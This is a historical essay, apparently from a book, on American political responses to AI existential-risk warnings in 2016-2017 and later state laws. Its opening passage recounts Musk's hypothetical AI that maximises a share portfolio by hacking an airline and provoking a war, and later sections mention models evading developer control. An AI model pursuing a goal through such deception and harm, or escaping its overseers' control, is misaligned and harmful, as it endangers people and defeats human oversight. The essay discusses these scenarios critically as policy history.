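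Musk said the most dangerous thing was "deep intelligence in the network", which could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases. He asked the governors to imagine an AI whose only goal was to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It might buy shares in defence companies, bet against consumer companies, and then start a war. To do that, it could hack an airline's routing system, send a passenger jet over a war zone, and tip off the forces below that an enemy aircraft was overhead. He was thinking of the Malaysia Airlines jet that a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. He stressed that he did not believe an AI had caused it.

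The portfolio story is a good way to show politicians Bostrom's point about badly stated goals. But it ends with a war, and Musk did not explain why people would be unable to switch the system off afterwards, so it does not describe an existential risk. His other examples showed that narrow AI was improving quickly, but they were weaker evidence that anyone was close to general AI.

The governors also had no way to check his claim to have seen the most advanced work. He had unusual access as co-chair of OpenAI, and Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, attributed his fear to his closeness to the technology. But some of those who soon contradicted him ran large AI laboratories or had spent their careers in the field. If equally good access led them to the opposite conclusion, a listener should not have given Musk's access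 much weight.

### What he asked for

Musk asked for different things at different points in the hour. He told Sandoval that companies were in a race in which any company whose competitor is building AI has to build it too or be crushed. He said regulators should therefore tell every company to "pause and make sure this is safe", and let them continue only once convinced that it was. He told Hickenlooper that the first job was to learn as much as possible. He suggested to Ducey a "standard regulatory agency" that would first learn what AI developers were doing, and would make rules for public safety once it understood the situation.

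An agency that studies AI is much easier to set up than a regulator that can pause work at every laboratory in the country. The agency needs expert staff and a way to get information from companies, while the regulator needs strong legal powers and some test of whether a system is safe. Musk described neither the powers nor the test.

Governors were also an odd audience for either request. Musk didn't specify which level of government should act, but the agencies he cited as models were mostly federal, such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. GeekWire (2017) interpreted his proposal as something like a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration", which no governor could create. A state could have regulated the laboratories within its borders, but he did not propose that. Nobody on stage mentioned that the White House council had called for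 monitoring AI nine months earlier.

Many states stop carmakers from selling directly to customers, which protects franchised dealers. Tesla wanted to sell directly, and Musk discussed the issue with governors in private but did not mention it in his public remarks. The Associated Press reported that he met Governor John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that Tesla said blocked it from selling cars there. Edwards said that Tesla had asked for the meeting, and that he told Musk to come to Louisiana and work out a compromise with the dealers. Musk also discussed direct sales in private meetings with Gina Raimondo of Rhode Island and Dannel Malloy of Connecticut.

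Musk's interest in selling cars does not show that he was insincere about AI, but the contrast between the two issues helps explain why his warning was hard to act on. On car sales, a governor knew which law Tesla objected to, who would defend it, and what a compromise might look like, while Musk gave the governors nothing comparable on AI.

### How the governors took it

Ducey, a Republican, said he had spent much of his time in office trying to get rid of regulations, and was surprised that Musk wanted new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said people would want to ban natural gas if someone described it only as an explosive gas that nobody could see or smell. He still didn't understand what kind of rules Musk had in mind "beyond slow down".

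Musk replied that insight should come before rules. He predicted that most AI companies, though not his own, would "squawk" that regulation would stifle innovation and drive the work to China. He didn't believe them, because Boeing had not moved to China to escape regulation. Higgins's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* reported the exchange as a dispute over whether to make new rules at all, but Musk had largely conceded Ducey's point about timing. He had no answer to Ducey's point about content and still did not name a rule.

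The comparison with Boeing is not very strong either. A company that wants to sell airliners in America needs American approval wherever it builds them, and a research team can move more easily than an aircraft factory. Musk then added that once government was aware of what was going on, people would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". This is unlikely to have reassured Ducey, because it suggested that Musk had already decided what the study should find.

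Hickenlooper was much more impressed. In an interview three days later, included in NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. "You could have heard a pin drop," he said, and he compared being in the room to being in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison.

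Other evidence about the mood is mixed. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a transcript of Musk's answer to Sandoval, records laughter when Musk admitted he didn't know what to do. This fits Hickenlooper's account, since he claimed only that the room went silent a couple of times. Terry McAuliffe, then governor of Virginia, recalled in 2025 that Musk had been "very, very dark" about AI and had scared a lot of the governors. But NBC News contacted nearly 20 attendees for *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different* (2025), and only McAuliffe could describe the session in any detail. Daugaard did not remember asking a question, and the association's executive director at the time did not recall the speech.

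Some former governors may have forgotten the speech after eight years, or preferred not to discuss Musk because he was working for President Trump by 2025. But if they had come to believe in a threat to civilization, they would probably remember when they first heard about it.

Hickenlooper gave a good political reason to act early, and he put it more clearly than Musk had. He told NPR that government usually steps in once something has got a little out of hand, and by then a rule means "taking away something from somebody who's already got it". But the danger he described was an attack with advanced weapons, or one that cut off a city's electricity or water. He had started from cybersecurity, which governors already worried about, and imagined a much worse version. A city can recover from a blackout, and the attackers he had in mind could just as well have been people using AI as AI acting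 on its own. He suggested that states bring together governors from both parties to work through possible solutions, as some were then doing on health care.

### What the governors did next

Musk's warning doesn't seem to have changed the direction of the National Governors Association's year-long initiative on new technology. The initiative already had staff and planned meetings, and it went ahead on the subjects that Sandoval had chosen before Musk spoke. In the association's account of the summer meeting, *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* (2017), the item on the session mentions the questions and answers with Musk in one sentence and doesn't mention AI. The association held an energy summit in Denver in October 2017. Its *Transportation Innovation Summit* followed alongside the 2018 consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, and covered electric and self-driving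 vehicles, drones and ride-sharing.

The association did take up AI later. *Governors Discuss Artificial Intelligence Risks and Regulatory Priorities* describes a Winter Meeting at which Burgum interviewed the investor Marc Andreessen about the technology's risks and benefits. In 2026 the National Governors Association had a working group on AI that was due to deliver a roadmap to governors in November. Its subject was the future of work, which Sandoval had originally asked about.

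Ducey's later record shows how regulation after the fact works with narrow AI. On 1 March 2018 he signed an order that allowed companies to test self-driving cars in Arizona with nobody inside. On 18 March an Uber test car, which did have a safety driver, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. Eight days later Ducey suspended Uber's tests in the state. Musk had complained about regulation that comes only after an accident, although Ducey acted much faster than Musk would have predicted. Ducey could suspend the tests because Arizona's government was still in charge after the accident, but Musk argued that a sufficiently bad accident with AI might leave nobody able to intervene.

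It is unclear whether Hickenlooper ever tried to form his group of governors. He returned to AI after he entered the US Senate in 2021. In July 2024 he and the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito introduced a bill under which a federal standards agency would write voluntary guidelines for independent evaluators, who could check companies' claims about their AI systems. This resembles the insight Musk had asked for in Providence, but the bill concerned AI products in general and was not aimed at existential risk.

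### Musk's clarification in August

Musk returned to the subject on 2 August, on a Tesla earnings call with investors. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his comments in full. He said that any risk to the public deserved "at least insight from the government", and that "insight is different from oversight". He said government should understand what was going on and then decide which rules were appropriate. He also said AI had great benefits, and dismissed claims that he was asking anyone to stop developing it as "straw man, hyperbole things".

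The complaint was only partly fair. Musk had told both Hickenlooper and Ducey that learning came first, and much of the press coverage gave this less attention than the killer robots. But he had also told Sandoval that regulators should make every company pause until they were convinced it was safe to go on, so people had some basis for thinking he wanted to hold up AI development.

Musk's remaining request in August was modest and close to what the White House council had recommended in 2016. It would have been easy to defend, because an agency that monitors AI is useful whether general AI is ten or fifty years away, and greater uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for monitoring. But he made this clearer request to investors waiting to hear about car production, not to the governors.

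### The quarrel with Zuckerberg

On Sunday 23 July, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, answered viewers' questions on live video. One viewer had watched an interview in which Musk called AI his biggest fear, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. According to CTV News (2017), Zuckerberg said he was really optimistic, didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and thought it was "pretty irresponsible". Axios quoted him as expecting AI to bring many improvements to people's lives within five to ten years. He was thinking of better health care and self-driving cars.

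Musk replied on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." When someone suggested that he make his case in a well-written blog post, he said a film about it was coming soon. That evening Zuckerberg posted about the benefits of AI and mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a computer vision conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, read this as a hint that Zuckerberg understood AI well.

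Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk had argued about whether the danger was real. The benefits Zuckerberg described would come from narrow AI in the near future. AI could deliver all of them and still become dangerous later, roughly as Gates had predicted in 2015. Musk didn't dispute the benefits, and had just told the governors that almost all new cars would drive themselves within ten years.

Zuckerberg's word "irresponsible" implied a serious objection, though he didn't spell it out. If public fear delays safer cars and better diagnosis, people will die who could have lived. Whether an early warning is worth that harm depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the warning reduces that likelihood, and neither man estimated either. Musk's retort addressed only Zuckerberg's competence. The award was no better as a reply, because people can be skilled at building systems that recognise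 images without knowing what a far more capable system would do.

### The researchers' objections

The researchers who replied to Musk raised several different objections, and they often ran them together.

Some thought it was too early to worry about AI. Andrew Ng, who had recently left his post as chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, had made the best-known form of this argument in 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later replied that AI development was more like planning to move people to Mars with no thought for what they would breathe when they arrived. The disagreement is about how long the preparation takes and whether anyone can usefully begin. Amodei and his colleagues had shown in 2016 that some of the research could start at once. Ng's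 point is stronger against detailed rules, because it is hard to write good ones for a technology that nobody has built, but it has little force against an agency that only monitors AI development.

Others disputed the evidence. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, did so in an interview with the news site TechCrunch, excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). He said people had seen AlphaGo win and concluded that the machine could do "just about anything". This was a fair criticism, since AlphaGo was the first piece of evidence that Musk had offered Hickenlooper. In an essay on his website, Brooks wrote that those who found AI frightening were vastly overestimating its current power and how quickly it would develop.

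TechCrunch's interviewer objected that Musk was talking about how smart AI was going to be, not how smart it already was. Brooks responded by asking what a regulation would do, and did not address the point about the future. Within about six years, companies were selling single systems that could write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. This weakens Brooks's argument that there was plenty of time, though it doesn't prove that Musk was right about the danger.

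Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, doubted that a machine would want power. He told NPR that the desire to dominate others was correlated with testosterone, not intelligence. This is close to Pinker's objection and has the same weakness. The AI in Musk's story about the share portfolio has no wish to dominate anybody, and starts a war because that is profitable. LeCun's remark is a better reply to Musk's image of robots in the street, so Musk was partly to blame for the misunderstanding.

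According to Vanian, Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, complained that many researchers had tried without success to teach Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in the *New York Times* that Musk's view "confuses A.I. science with science fiction". But Etzioni objected less to regulation than to the danger Musk chose to emphasize. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni (2017) accepted that there were valid concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy, and suggested rules of his own.

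NPR also turned from existential risk to nearer problems, and did so for a much larger audience. *Elon Musk* (Shahani, 2017) transcribes the broadcast, in which the presenter called Musk's warning "remarkably vague" and asked Aarti Shahani, the network's technology reporter, to explain it. She said that politicians should pay attention to the few companies that were stockpiling data, and gave the example of Uber drivers who might lose their jobs because prejudiced passengers gave them low ratings. An official who took up that case would have a company to question, a practice to forbid and people to protect. Existential risk offered none of these in 2017, so officials who had to choose were likely to put nearer problems first.

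Brooks made the most useful objection to the remedy, arguing that a rule is pointless unless it changes what somebody does. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked. Ducey had asked much the same question in Providence. Musk could have pointed to the race between companies, since he wanted them to stop until regulators were satisfied. But nobody can enforce such a rule without deciding which systems it covers and what counts as safe. Altman's 2015 proposal had answered Brooks's question by naming several specific behaviours, but Musk hadn't given such answers. The libertarian magazine Reason had a different complaint. In *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle*, it criticized the passage about pausing and accused him of summoning the "demon" of regulation. The August clarification partly answered this complaint, because study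 alone does not delay anybody's work.

Finally, some critics objected to Musk himself. Two days after the speech, Brooks told an audience at MIT, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. KPBS repeated a line from a *Vanity Fair* profile in which critics suspected Musk of "buffing his brand". Musk's motives don't settle whether AI is dangerous, and he was asking for rules that would bind his own companies too. Brooks's remark had more substance than the one about branding. A Tesla driver had died in Florida in May 2016 while the car's Autopilot system was steering, and a government that couldn't judge the safety of that system was unlikely to be able to judge a more advanced one. If Musk had offered regulators early insight into Autopilot, he would have given the governors the concrete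 example that his speech lacked.

### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

California answered Brooks's question eight years later, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025. The act applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which it defines as those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The act also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

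The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below human extinction, but one of the routes to catastrophe the act lists is a model evading the control of its developer or user, which is the core of the fear Musk had conveyed. The act is binding and gives a state office an ongoing duty.

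New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) reports that the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them and publish annual reports. This office is the closest thing any state has enacted to the agency that Musk described to Ducey. Illinois also legislated on a harm nearer than human extinction when it barred AI systems from providing psychotherapy in August 2025.

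Republican governors had also moved far from Ducey's position. Pluribus News' *Trump’s AI preemption push sparks GOP outcry in states* reported that when Trump announced in late 2025 that he would sign an order against state regulation of AI, several Republican governors objected that states had to act if Congress would not.

It is hard to trace any of this to Musk's speech in Providence. Newsom, Hochul and J.B. Pritzker of Illinois all became governors after 2017. The California act grew out of a bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced in 2024, after ChatGPT had made the abilities of AI obvious to almost everyone. The clearest link to Musk is that he publicly endorsed that bill in August 2024. He wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years and that California should probably pass the bill. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models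 down completely, which is a specific change of behaviour of the kind Brooks had asked Musk to name. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later and asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report when he wrote the version that passed.

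## Hillary Clinton's account of the 2016 campaign

Hillary Clinton wrote in her 2017 memoir that the campaign had left her increasingly alarmed about AI, and that her staff had dreaded her saying so in public. The plans her campaign published in 2016 mention AI only as a field in which America should lead. The memoir is good evidence that she had heard the warnings about AI by the summer of 2017, but weaker evidence of what she thought of them as a candidate.

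### The passage on page 241

Clinton's memoir *What Happened* (Clinton, 2017), published on 12 September 2017, contains one paragraph on existential risk from AI. She writes that technologists like Musk, Altman and Gates, and physicists like Hawking, have warned that AI "could one day pose an existential security threat". She quotes Musk's phrase "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", and asks whether the reader has ever seen a film in which machines start thinking for themselves "that ends well".

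She then recalls coming home "more alarmed about this" from every visit to Silicon Valley during the campaign. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she adds. She concludes that policymakers need to keep up with technology "instead of always playing catch-up".

Clinton's only argument for the danger is the standing of the people who warned of it. She doesn't mention badly stated goals or machines that improve themselves, and her question about films brings to mind the version of the risk that researchers found easiest to dismiss. The phrase "existential security threat" is also ambiguous, since a reader in Washington could take it to mean a threat to the country rather than to humanity. She doesn't mention that Musk and Altman had both asked for regulation, and her conclusion would be just as sensible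 if AI posed no danger.

### Robots and jobs

The paragraph belongs to a longer argument about automation. Manning's *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'* reports that Clinton calls herself "less-than-tech-savvy" and traces her concerns to "a series of alarming conversations with leading technologists in Silicon Valley". She feared that driverless vehicles could take the jobs of millions of truck and taxi drivers. She also notes that some economists thought automation might leave a third of American men aged 25 to 54 out of work by 2050. Her fear for the drivers was reasonable, since Obama's economic advisers had estimated in December 2016 that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs.

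This makes it harder to tell what alarmed her in Silicon Valley. Read on its own, the paragraph suggests that she feared machines that think for themselves, but she could have written nearly the same sentences if the technologists had mostly told her about driverless trucks. The phrase "the rise of the robots" fits either fear. *Rise of the Robots* was also the title of a well-known 2015 book by Martin Ford about mass unemployment, not extinction.

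Clinton expresses regret about basic income as well as AI. Manning mentions her early interest in campaigning on a basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, which she called "Alaska for America" after the yearly dividend that Alaska pays its residents from its oil wealth. She dropped the idea because she couldn't make the numbers work, and in the memoir she wonders whether she should have embraced it anyway and settled the details later. By 2017 she thought her campaign had been too cautious, and her remark about the robots fits that view.

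### What she heard and what she read

At least one part of the passage, Musk's phrase about the greatest risk, came from public sources after the election. Musk used it when speaking to the state governors on 15 July 2017, 59 days before the book appeared. Clinton or someone helping her must have added it very late, so it cannot have alarmed her in 2016.

Musk, Gates, Hawking and Altman had all given their warnings by March 2015, before Clinton announced that she was running, so she could have read about them at any point in the campaign. News stories usually named Musk, Gates and Hawking together. Altman was much less famous then. His inclusion in the list suggests that somebody involved with the book had read more than the headlines or knew people in his circle, but it doesn't show that Clinton had spoken to him.

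In the passage, Clinton names nobody she met in Silicon Valley and gives no dates. Many of her trips there were to raise money, so her hosts would often have been executives and investors. Less is known about these conversations than about Musk's warning to Obama, for which there is a named speaker, a year and a partial acknowledgement from the president. The conversations may well have alarmed her, but at least some of the words she used to express that alarm in 2017 came from the news.

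### The technology agenda of June 2016

On 28 June 2016 Clinton visited Galvanize, a training centre for technology workers in Denver, and released her campaign's long technology agenda. *Hillary Clinton's Initiative on Technology and Innovation* (2016) mentions machine learning, the methods behind systems such as AlphaGo, twice. She promised larger research budgets for the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly so that America would "continue to lead the world" in machine learning. The other mention is in a list of coming "technology revolutions", between autonomous vehicles and blockchain applications for public services.

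Clinton's agenda included nothing on the safety of AI systems, though the federal spending it proposed would have helped AI advance faster. It also encouraged driverless cars, which would soon worry her, and promised support for next-generation wireless networks partly because such cars would use them.

In her speech that day, Clinton presented technology as the solution to lost jobs. She described a programme in eastern Kentucky that trained former coal miners as computer programmers, and regretted that poor internet access held it back. She had also met Colorado's governor, John Hickenlooper, to discuss training workers, a year before he heard Musk speak in Providence. She came closest to the fears in her memoir when she promised to update the safety net "as the nature of work in America changes".

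Readers outside the campaign interpreted the agenda similarly. In *Clinton Unveils New Tech and Innovation Agenda*, written for an association of computing researchers, Sakuma (2016) thought the agenda continued Obama's efforts to expand federally supported research. In *Campaign 2016*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Davidson and Pooler found that it focused mainly on science education, entrepreneurship and growth. SSTI, which promotes technology-based economic development, noted that most coverage stressed broadband, computer science lessons and relief on student debt. A shorter version for voters, Hillary for America's *Technology and innovation*, does not contain the words AI, robots or automation.

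In a July 2015 speech on the economy, Clinton said that technology and trade were displacing blue-collar jobs, and that the "gig economy", in which people find short jobs through apps, raised hard questions about workers' protections. But Lawyers, Guns & Money, a political blog, reported on a talk whose speaker complained that no candidate had meaningfully discussed automation, though he gave Clinton some credit on the gig economy. His complaint was about unemployment, the easiest part of the subject to raise with voters.

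### The debates and the other candidates

The three debates between Clinton and Trump produced no well-known exchange about AI. The topics announced for the first and third debates included prosperity, national security, immigration and the Supreme Court, but not technology. When jobs came up in the first debate, Trump said they were moving to Mexico, and Clinton promised new ones in fields such as advanced manufacturing and renewable energy. In the summer of 2016, a coalition of scientific organisations sent the candidates twenty questions on topics from vaccination to ocean health, but none was about AI.

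The two nominees did argue about nuclear war, another possible end to civilization. In the first debate Clinton said that a man who could be provoked by a tweet should not have his fingers near the nuclear codes, and Trump called nuclear weapons the greatest problem in the world. So candidates could talk about catastrophe on national television without seeming eccentric. Voters already knew what nuclear weapons were, and they could act on Clinton's warning by voting against Trump. Superintelligence was unfamiliar to voters in 2016, and a warning about it gave them no similar way to act.

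Trump is not known for any statement on existential risk from AI during the campaign. He may have made a passing remark in one of his many speeches and interviews, but it was not one of his themes. On the day Clinton released her agenda, he was in Monessen, Pennsylvania, blaming trade deals and globalisation for the loss of factory jobs. A few weeks after he won, a newspaper interviewer raised the prospect that robots would take over factory work. Trump agreed and said that America would make the robots too.

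Trump also had a supporter who knew about the warnings, the investor Peter Thiel, who had given money to MIRI and was one of OpenAI's first backers. Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention in July 2016, where he complained that government technology was out of date and that nuclear bases still used floppy disks. Both nominees therefore had access to people who knew the argument, but neither campaigned on it.

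Zoltan Istvan came much closer. He ran for the Transhumanist Party, which wanted to use technology to overcome ageing and death, and toured the country in a bus made to look like a coffin. In 2015 he had written that a global arms race to create a superintelligence was coming. His platform included national and global safeguards against abusive technology and other "planetary perils". But he had no prospect of winning a state, and his main message was that science could defeat death. An adviser who wanted Clinton to avoid the subject could have cited his campaign as a reason.

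The White House council published its report, which included a sentence about extinction, 27 days before the election. The report did not become an issue in the campaign.

### The interview with Hugh Hewitt

Clinton discussed AI again in an interview with the conservative radio host Hugh Hewitt that aired on 22 November 2017 (The Washington Times, 2017). According to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, Hewitt had asked her about "big tech". She replied that Gates, Musk and Hawking were "sounding an alarm that we're not hearing", and summarized their warning as "artificial intelligence is not our friend".

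Business Insider's *Artificial intelligence is not our friend* has the longest quotations from Clinton about her worries. She said AI could help people in many ways "if it is properly understood and contained", but that driverless cars would put drivers out of work and the country was "totally unprepared for that". She also said that connected devices would record everything people said and wrote, and that "it can be manipulated against us". Others could use such data, she said, to sell products, to stalk children, or for "weaponizing information for political purposes".

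The last example was relevant to her own campaign. A few weeks earlier, Facebook, Google and Twitter had testified to Congress about Russia's use of their platforms during the election she lost. The word "contained" might reflect the fear that people could lose control of AI, but she did not develop the idea. Ten weeks after the memoir came out, she cited the same famous people to support a warning about jobs and surveillance.

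The Verge complained in *Hillary Clinton says America is 'totally unprepared' for the impact of AI* (2017) that Clinton had "conflated a few separate focuses of AI anxiety". Musk and Hawking worried mainly about superintelligent computers, not near-term automation. Digital surveillance was widespread well before the recent advances in machine learning, as the American government's PRISM programme showed. The Verge agreed with her about jobs, citing a study which suggested that each new industrial robot permanently removed between 3 and 5.6 local jobs.

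The criticism is fair, but the confusion didn't start with Clinton. The Verge left Gates out of its correction, and Gates had talked about jobs and superintelligence in the same answer in 2015. In one reply to Sandoval, Musk had moved from robots that kill people to robots that take jobs. Hawking had written in December 2016 that AI was likely to extend the destruction of jobs deep into the middle classes. A busy politician who listened to all three could reasonably conclude that unemployment was part of what worried them. Her account omitted the claim that set their warning apart, that people might be unable to correct the mistake afterwards.

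Driverless cars were an especially poor example of Musk's concerns. As The Daily Dot pointed out, he was one of their biggest advocates, and researchers believed that fully autonomous vehicles could save up to 1.5 million lives over 50 years. He did expect robots to take many jobs, but he wanted government to slow the development of advanced AI rather than that of his cars.

### The commission she says she wanted

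Brown's *Hillary Clinton Reveals How She Would Have Tackled the A.I. Era* reports that Clinton also told Hewitt she had wanted, if elected, to have "a kind of blue ribbon commission" of experts from many fields decide what America's policy on AI should be. Brown explains that such a commission brings together nonpartisan experts and other notable people to examine a major problem, and gives the Warren Commission on the assassination of President Kennedy as an example.

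The 2016 agenda proposed a commission on digital security to help technology companies and law enforcement agree on how to investigate crimes while preserving privacy, so Clinton was evidently willing to promise a commission on a technical subject in an election year. The agenda does not mention the commission on AI, although that is where it would most naturally have appeared. She may have thought of it after June, or kept it for after the election.

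It is also doubtful how much the commission would have done about existential risk. Eldred (2017), in *Hillary Clinton's Narrow AI Take*, was glad that a famous politician had raised AI but "vexed" that she treated it as a single threat that one policy could address. He asked how a single commission could produce a unified policy for AI's effects on warfare, policing, transport, employment, privacy and, at some point, existential risk. He wanted lawmakers in general to understand AI much better.

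Eldred's objection works well against a commission on AI in general but less well against one on existential risk, which would have had a narrower subject and, in 2016, only a few laboratories to watch. But the topics Clinton gave Hewitt were jobs and data. These would probably have taken up most of the commission's time, since drivers have unions to lobby for them and the use of data affects everyone. The White House study had just covered similar topics and had put off the long-term question.

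Trump's administration showed less interest, even in the nearer problem of job losses. Brown quotes Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary, who said in March 2017 that AI taking jobs was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. Clinton would very likely have paid AI more attention. Eldred went further and assumed that AI policy would have been "a focus of the Clinton administration", but one remark about a commission is weak evidence for that.

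### What a memoir after a defeat can prove

Clinton had reasons to remember her alarm as stronger than it was. She was explaining a defeat, and having seen a danger early would make her look wiser. She no longer had to win over voters in Iowa, so the warning carried little political risk. Musk's speech and his quarrel with Zuckerberg had also made AI a prominent subject that summer, as she was finishing the book, and she may have read a current worry back into the campaign.

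Several details make Clinton's account more credible. If she had wanted credit for foresight, she probably would not have admitted to keeping quiet or joked about it. Her staff could also have contradicted her. Their fear is the strongest evidence, because they had little reason to worry about a speech on robots unless she had been talking about robots in private. She was probably exaggerating for effect, but she had no obvious reason to make up the whole story.

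Megan Smith, Obama's chief technology officer until January 2017, made a similar shift at about the same time. In November 2017 she said that the "robot apocalypse" Hawking and Musk were talking about "could happen" (Shen, 2017). She hoped to avoid it by broadening participation in technology and thinking harder about values. In October 2016 she had signed the letter that called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years. The two statements are compatible, since the danger could come later, but the emphasis had changed. Perhaps both women felt freer to speak once they were out of politics, or perhaps Musk had made the subject harder to avoid in interviews; the timing fits both explanations.

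Clinton had therefore probably heard some version of the warning by 2016, and she may have believed it. She ranked it below everything else in her technology agenda, including patent lawsuits and copyright in works whose owners cannot be found. Emails or notes from her staff in 2016 would be much better evidence of how seriously she took it than the memoir is.

### Whether silence was reasonable

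Clinton's silence about AI risk was sensible as a way to win votes in Iowa, because the issue was unlikely to decide many votes, whatever voters thought of it. She won the state's Democratic caucuses on 1 February 2016 by about a quarter of a percentage point over Bernie Sanders, who talked constantly about wages and Wall Street. AlphaGo had not yet beaten Lee Sedol and the White House had not announced its study, so few people in the audience would have had a recent reason to think about advanced AI.

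The warning would also have fit her opponents' picture of her. In the review excerpted in Political Wire's *Thomas Frank reviews Hillary Clinton's What Happened* (2017), the writer Thomas Frank mocked her for "hobnobbing with officers from Facebook and Google" and thought she should have tempered her technocratic style with some populist outrage. If she had come back from meetings with rich technologists and told Iowans to fear a machine that didn't exist yet, she would have reinforced his criticism.

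She could have raised automation as a threat to jobs with less risk of ridicule. Trump blamed foreign factories and immigrants for lost work, and she could have blamed robots, which would have been at least partly true. In November she lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so almost any change of message might have mattered. But talking about automation could have lost her votes as well as won them. Trump promised to bring the old jobs back, and to be honest about automation she would have had to say that many of them were gone for good.

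Fear of ridicule explains the agenda less well. Few voters read a document of that length, and few would have noticed an extra sentence promising research on the safety of advanced AI among the promises on export controls and data transfers. Obama's officials put far stranger material in a public report that October and suffered no visible political harm. Clinton could also have prepared an AI commission without mentioning it at town halls, because a president doesn't need a mandate from voters to appoint one.

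## Congress from the first AI hearing to the first AI bill

Three weeks after the 2016 election, a Senate subcommittee asked four AI experts whether Elon Musk was right to fear the technology. The experts saw no imminent danger and asked mainly for research funding. In December 2017, members of both parties introduced the first bill on AI as a whole. It defined artificial general intelligence but did not mention the risk of losing control of it. Neither chamber voted on the bill.

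### The witnesses

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had finished second to Trump in the party's primaries, chaired the hearing, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 November 2016. Four of the five announced witnesses testified. The fifth, Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at a Texas cancer centre, did not. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) listed all five but warned that the list might change, and a press release from Cruz's office, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, said he had invited them. Only four appear in the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*, written that day, and Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) describes the same four in the order they spoke.

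The four witnesses were Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington; Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon; Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief technology officer; and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who talked mainly about spacecraft. Horvitz and Moore had both spoken at the White House's safety workshop in Pittsburgh that June, and OpenAI had helped to produce the paper on AI accidents that several speakers discussed there. Nobody from MIRI or Bostrom's institute testified, so the senators heard much the same range of opinion as Obama's officials had, but without the most worried views.

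Cruz called this the first congressional hearing on AI. It was the first devoted solely to AI, as his office put it, but the Joint Economic Committee's *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016) had covered some of the same topics in May.

### Skynet and the demon

In his opening statement, Cruz compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He recalled how IBM's computers had won at chess and on a television quiz show, but left out AlphaGo, the newest and most striking evidence of progress. He worried that America might lose its lead to China, Russia or another foreign government. He said Congress would have to consider privacy and the effects on workplaces, and he closed by referring to "potential threats" without naming any.

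Cruz raised the long-term danger when he questioned the panel. Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, reports that "in a nod to Terminator" he asked whether anyone knew "when Skynet goes online", referring to the AI that turns on humanity in those films. Engadget dismissed the line as a limp joke. According to the Computing Research Association, Cruz also asked whether Musk was right that people might be "summoning the demon". That question was fair, and it shows that by 2016 Musk's warning at MIT had reached at least one senator who could call a hearing.

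Horvitz answered that AI attracted a lot of hyperbole, especially in Hollywood, and that current technology was nowhere near Skynet. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" that could search only the space people prescribed for them. Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). He thought it was more important to work on questions people could already answer.

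These answers dealt with an imminent danger, but Musk had given no date when he spoke at MIT of the demon. Brockman's range deserved more attention than it got. Its lower end was 2026, though Obama's advisers had called human-level AI very unlikely before 2036. But its upper end was 2116, so a senator could just as easily take the range as a reason to wait. None of the main press accounts mentions a senator asking what the government should do if the lower figure proved right.

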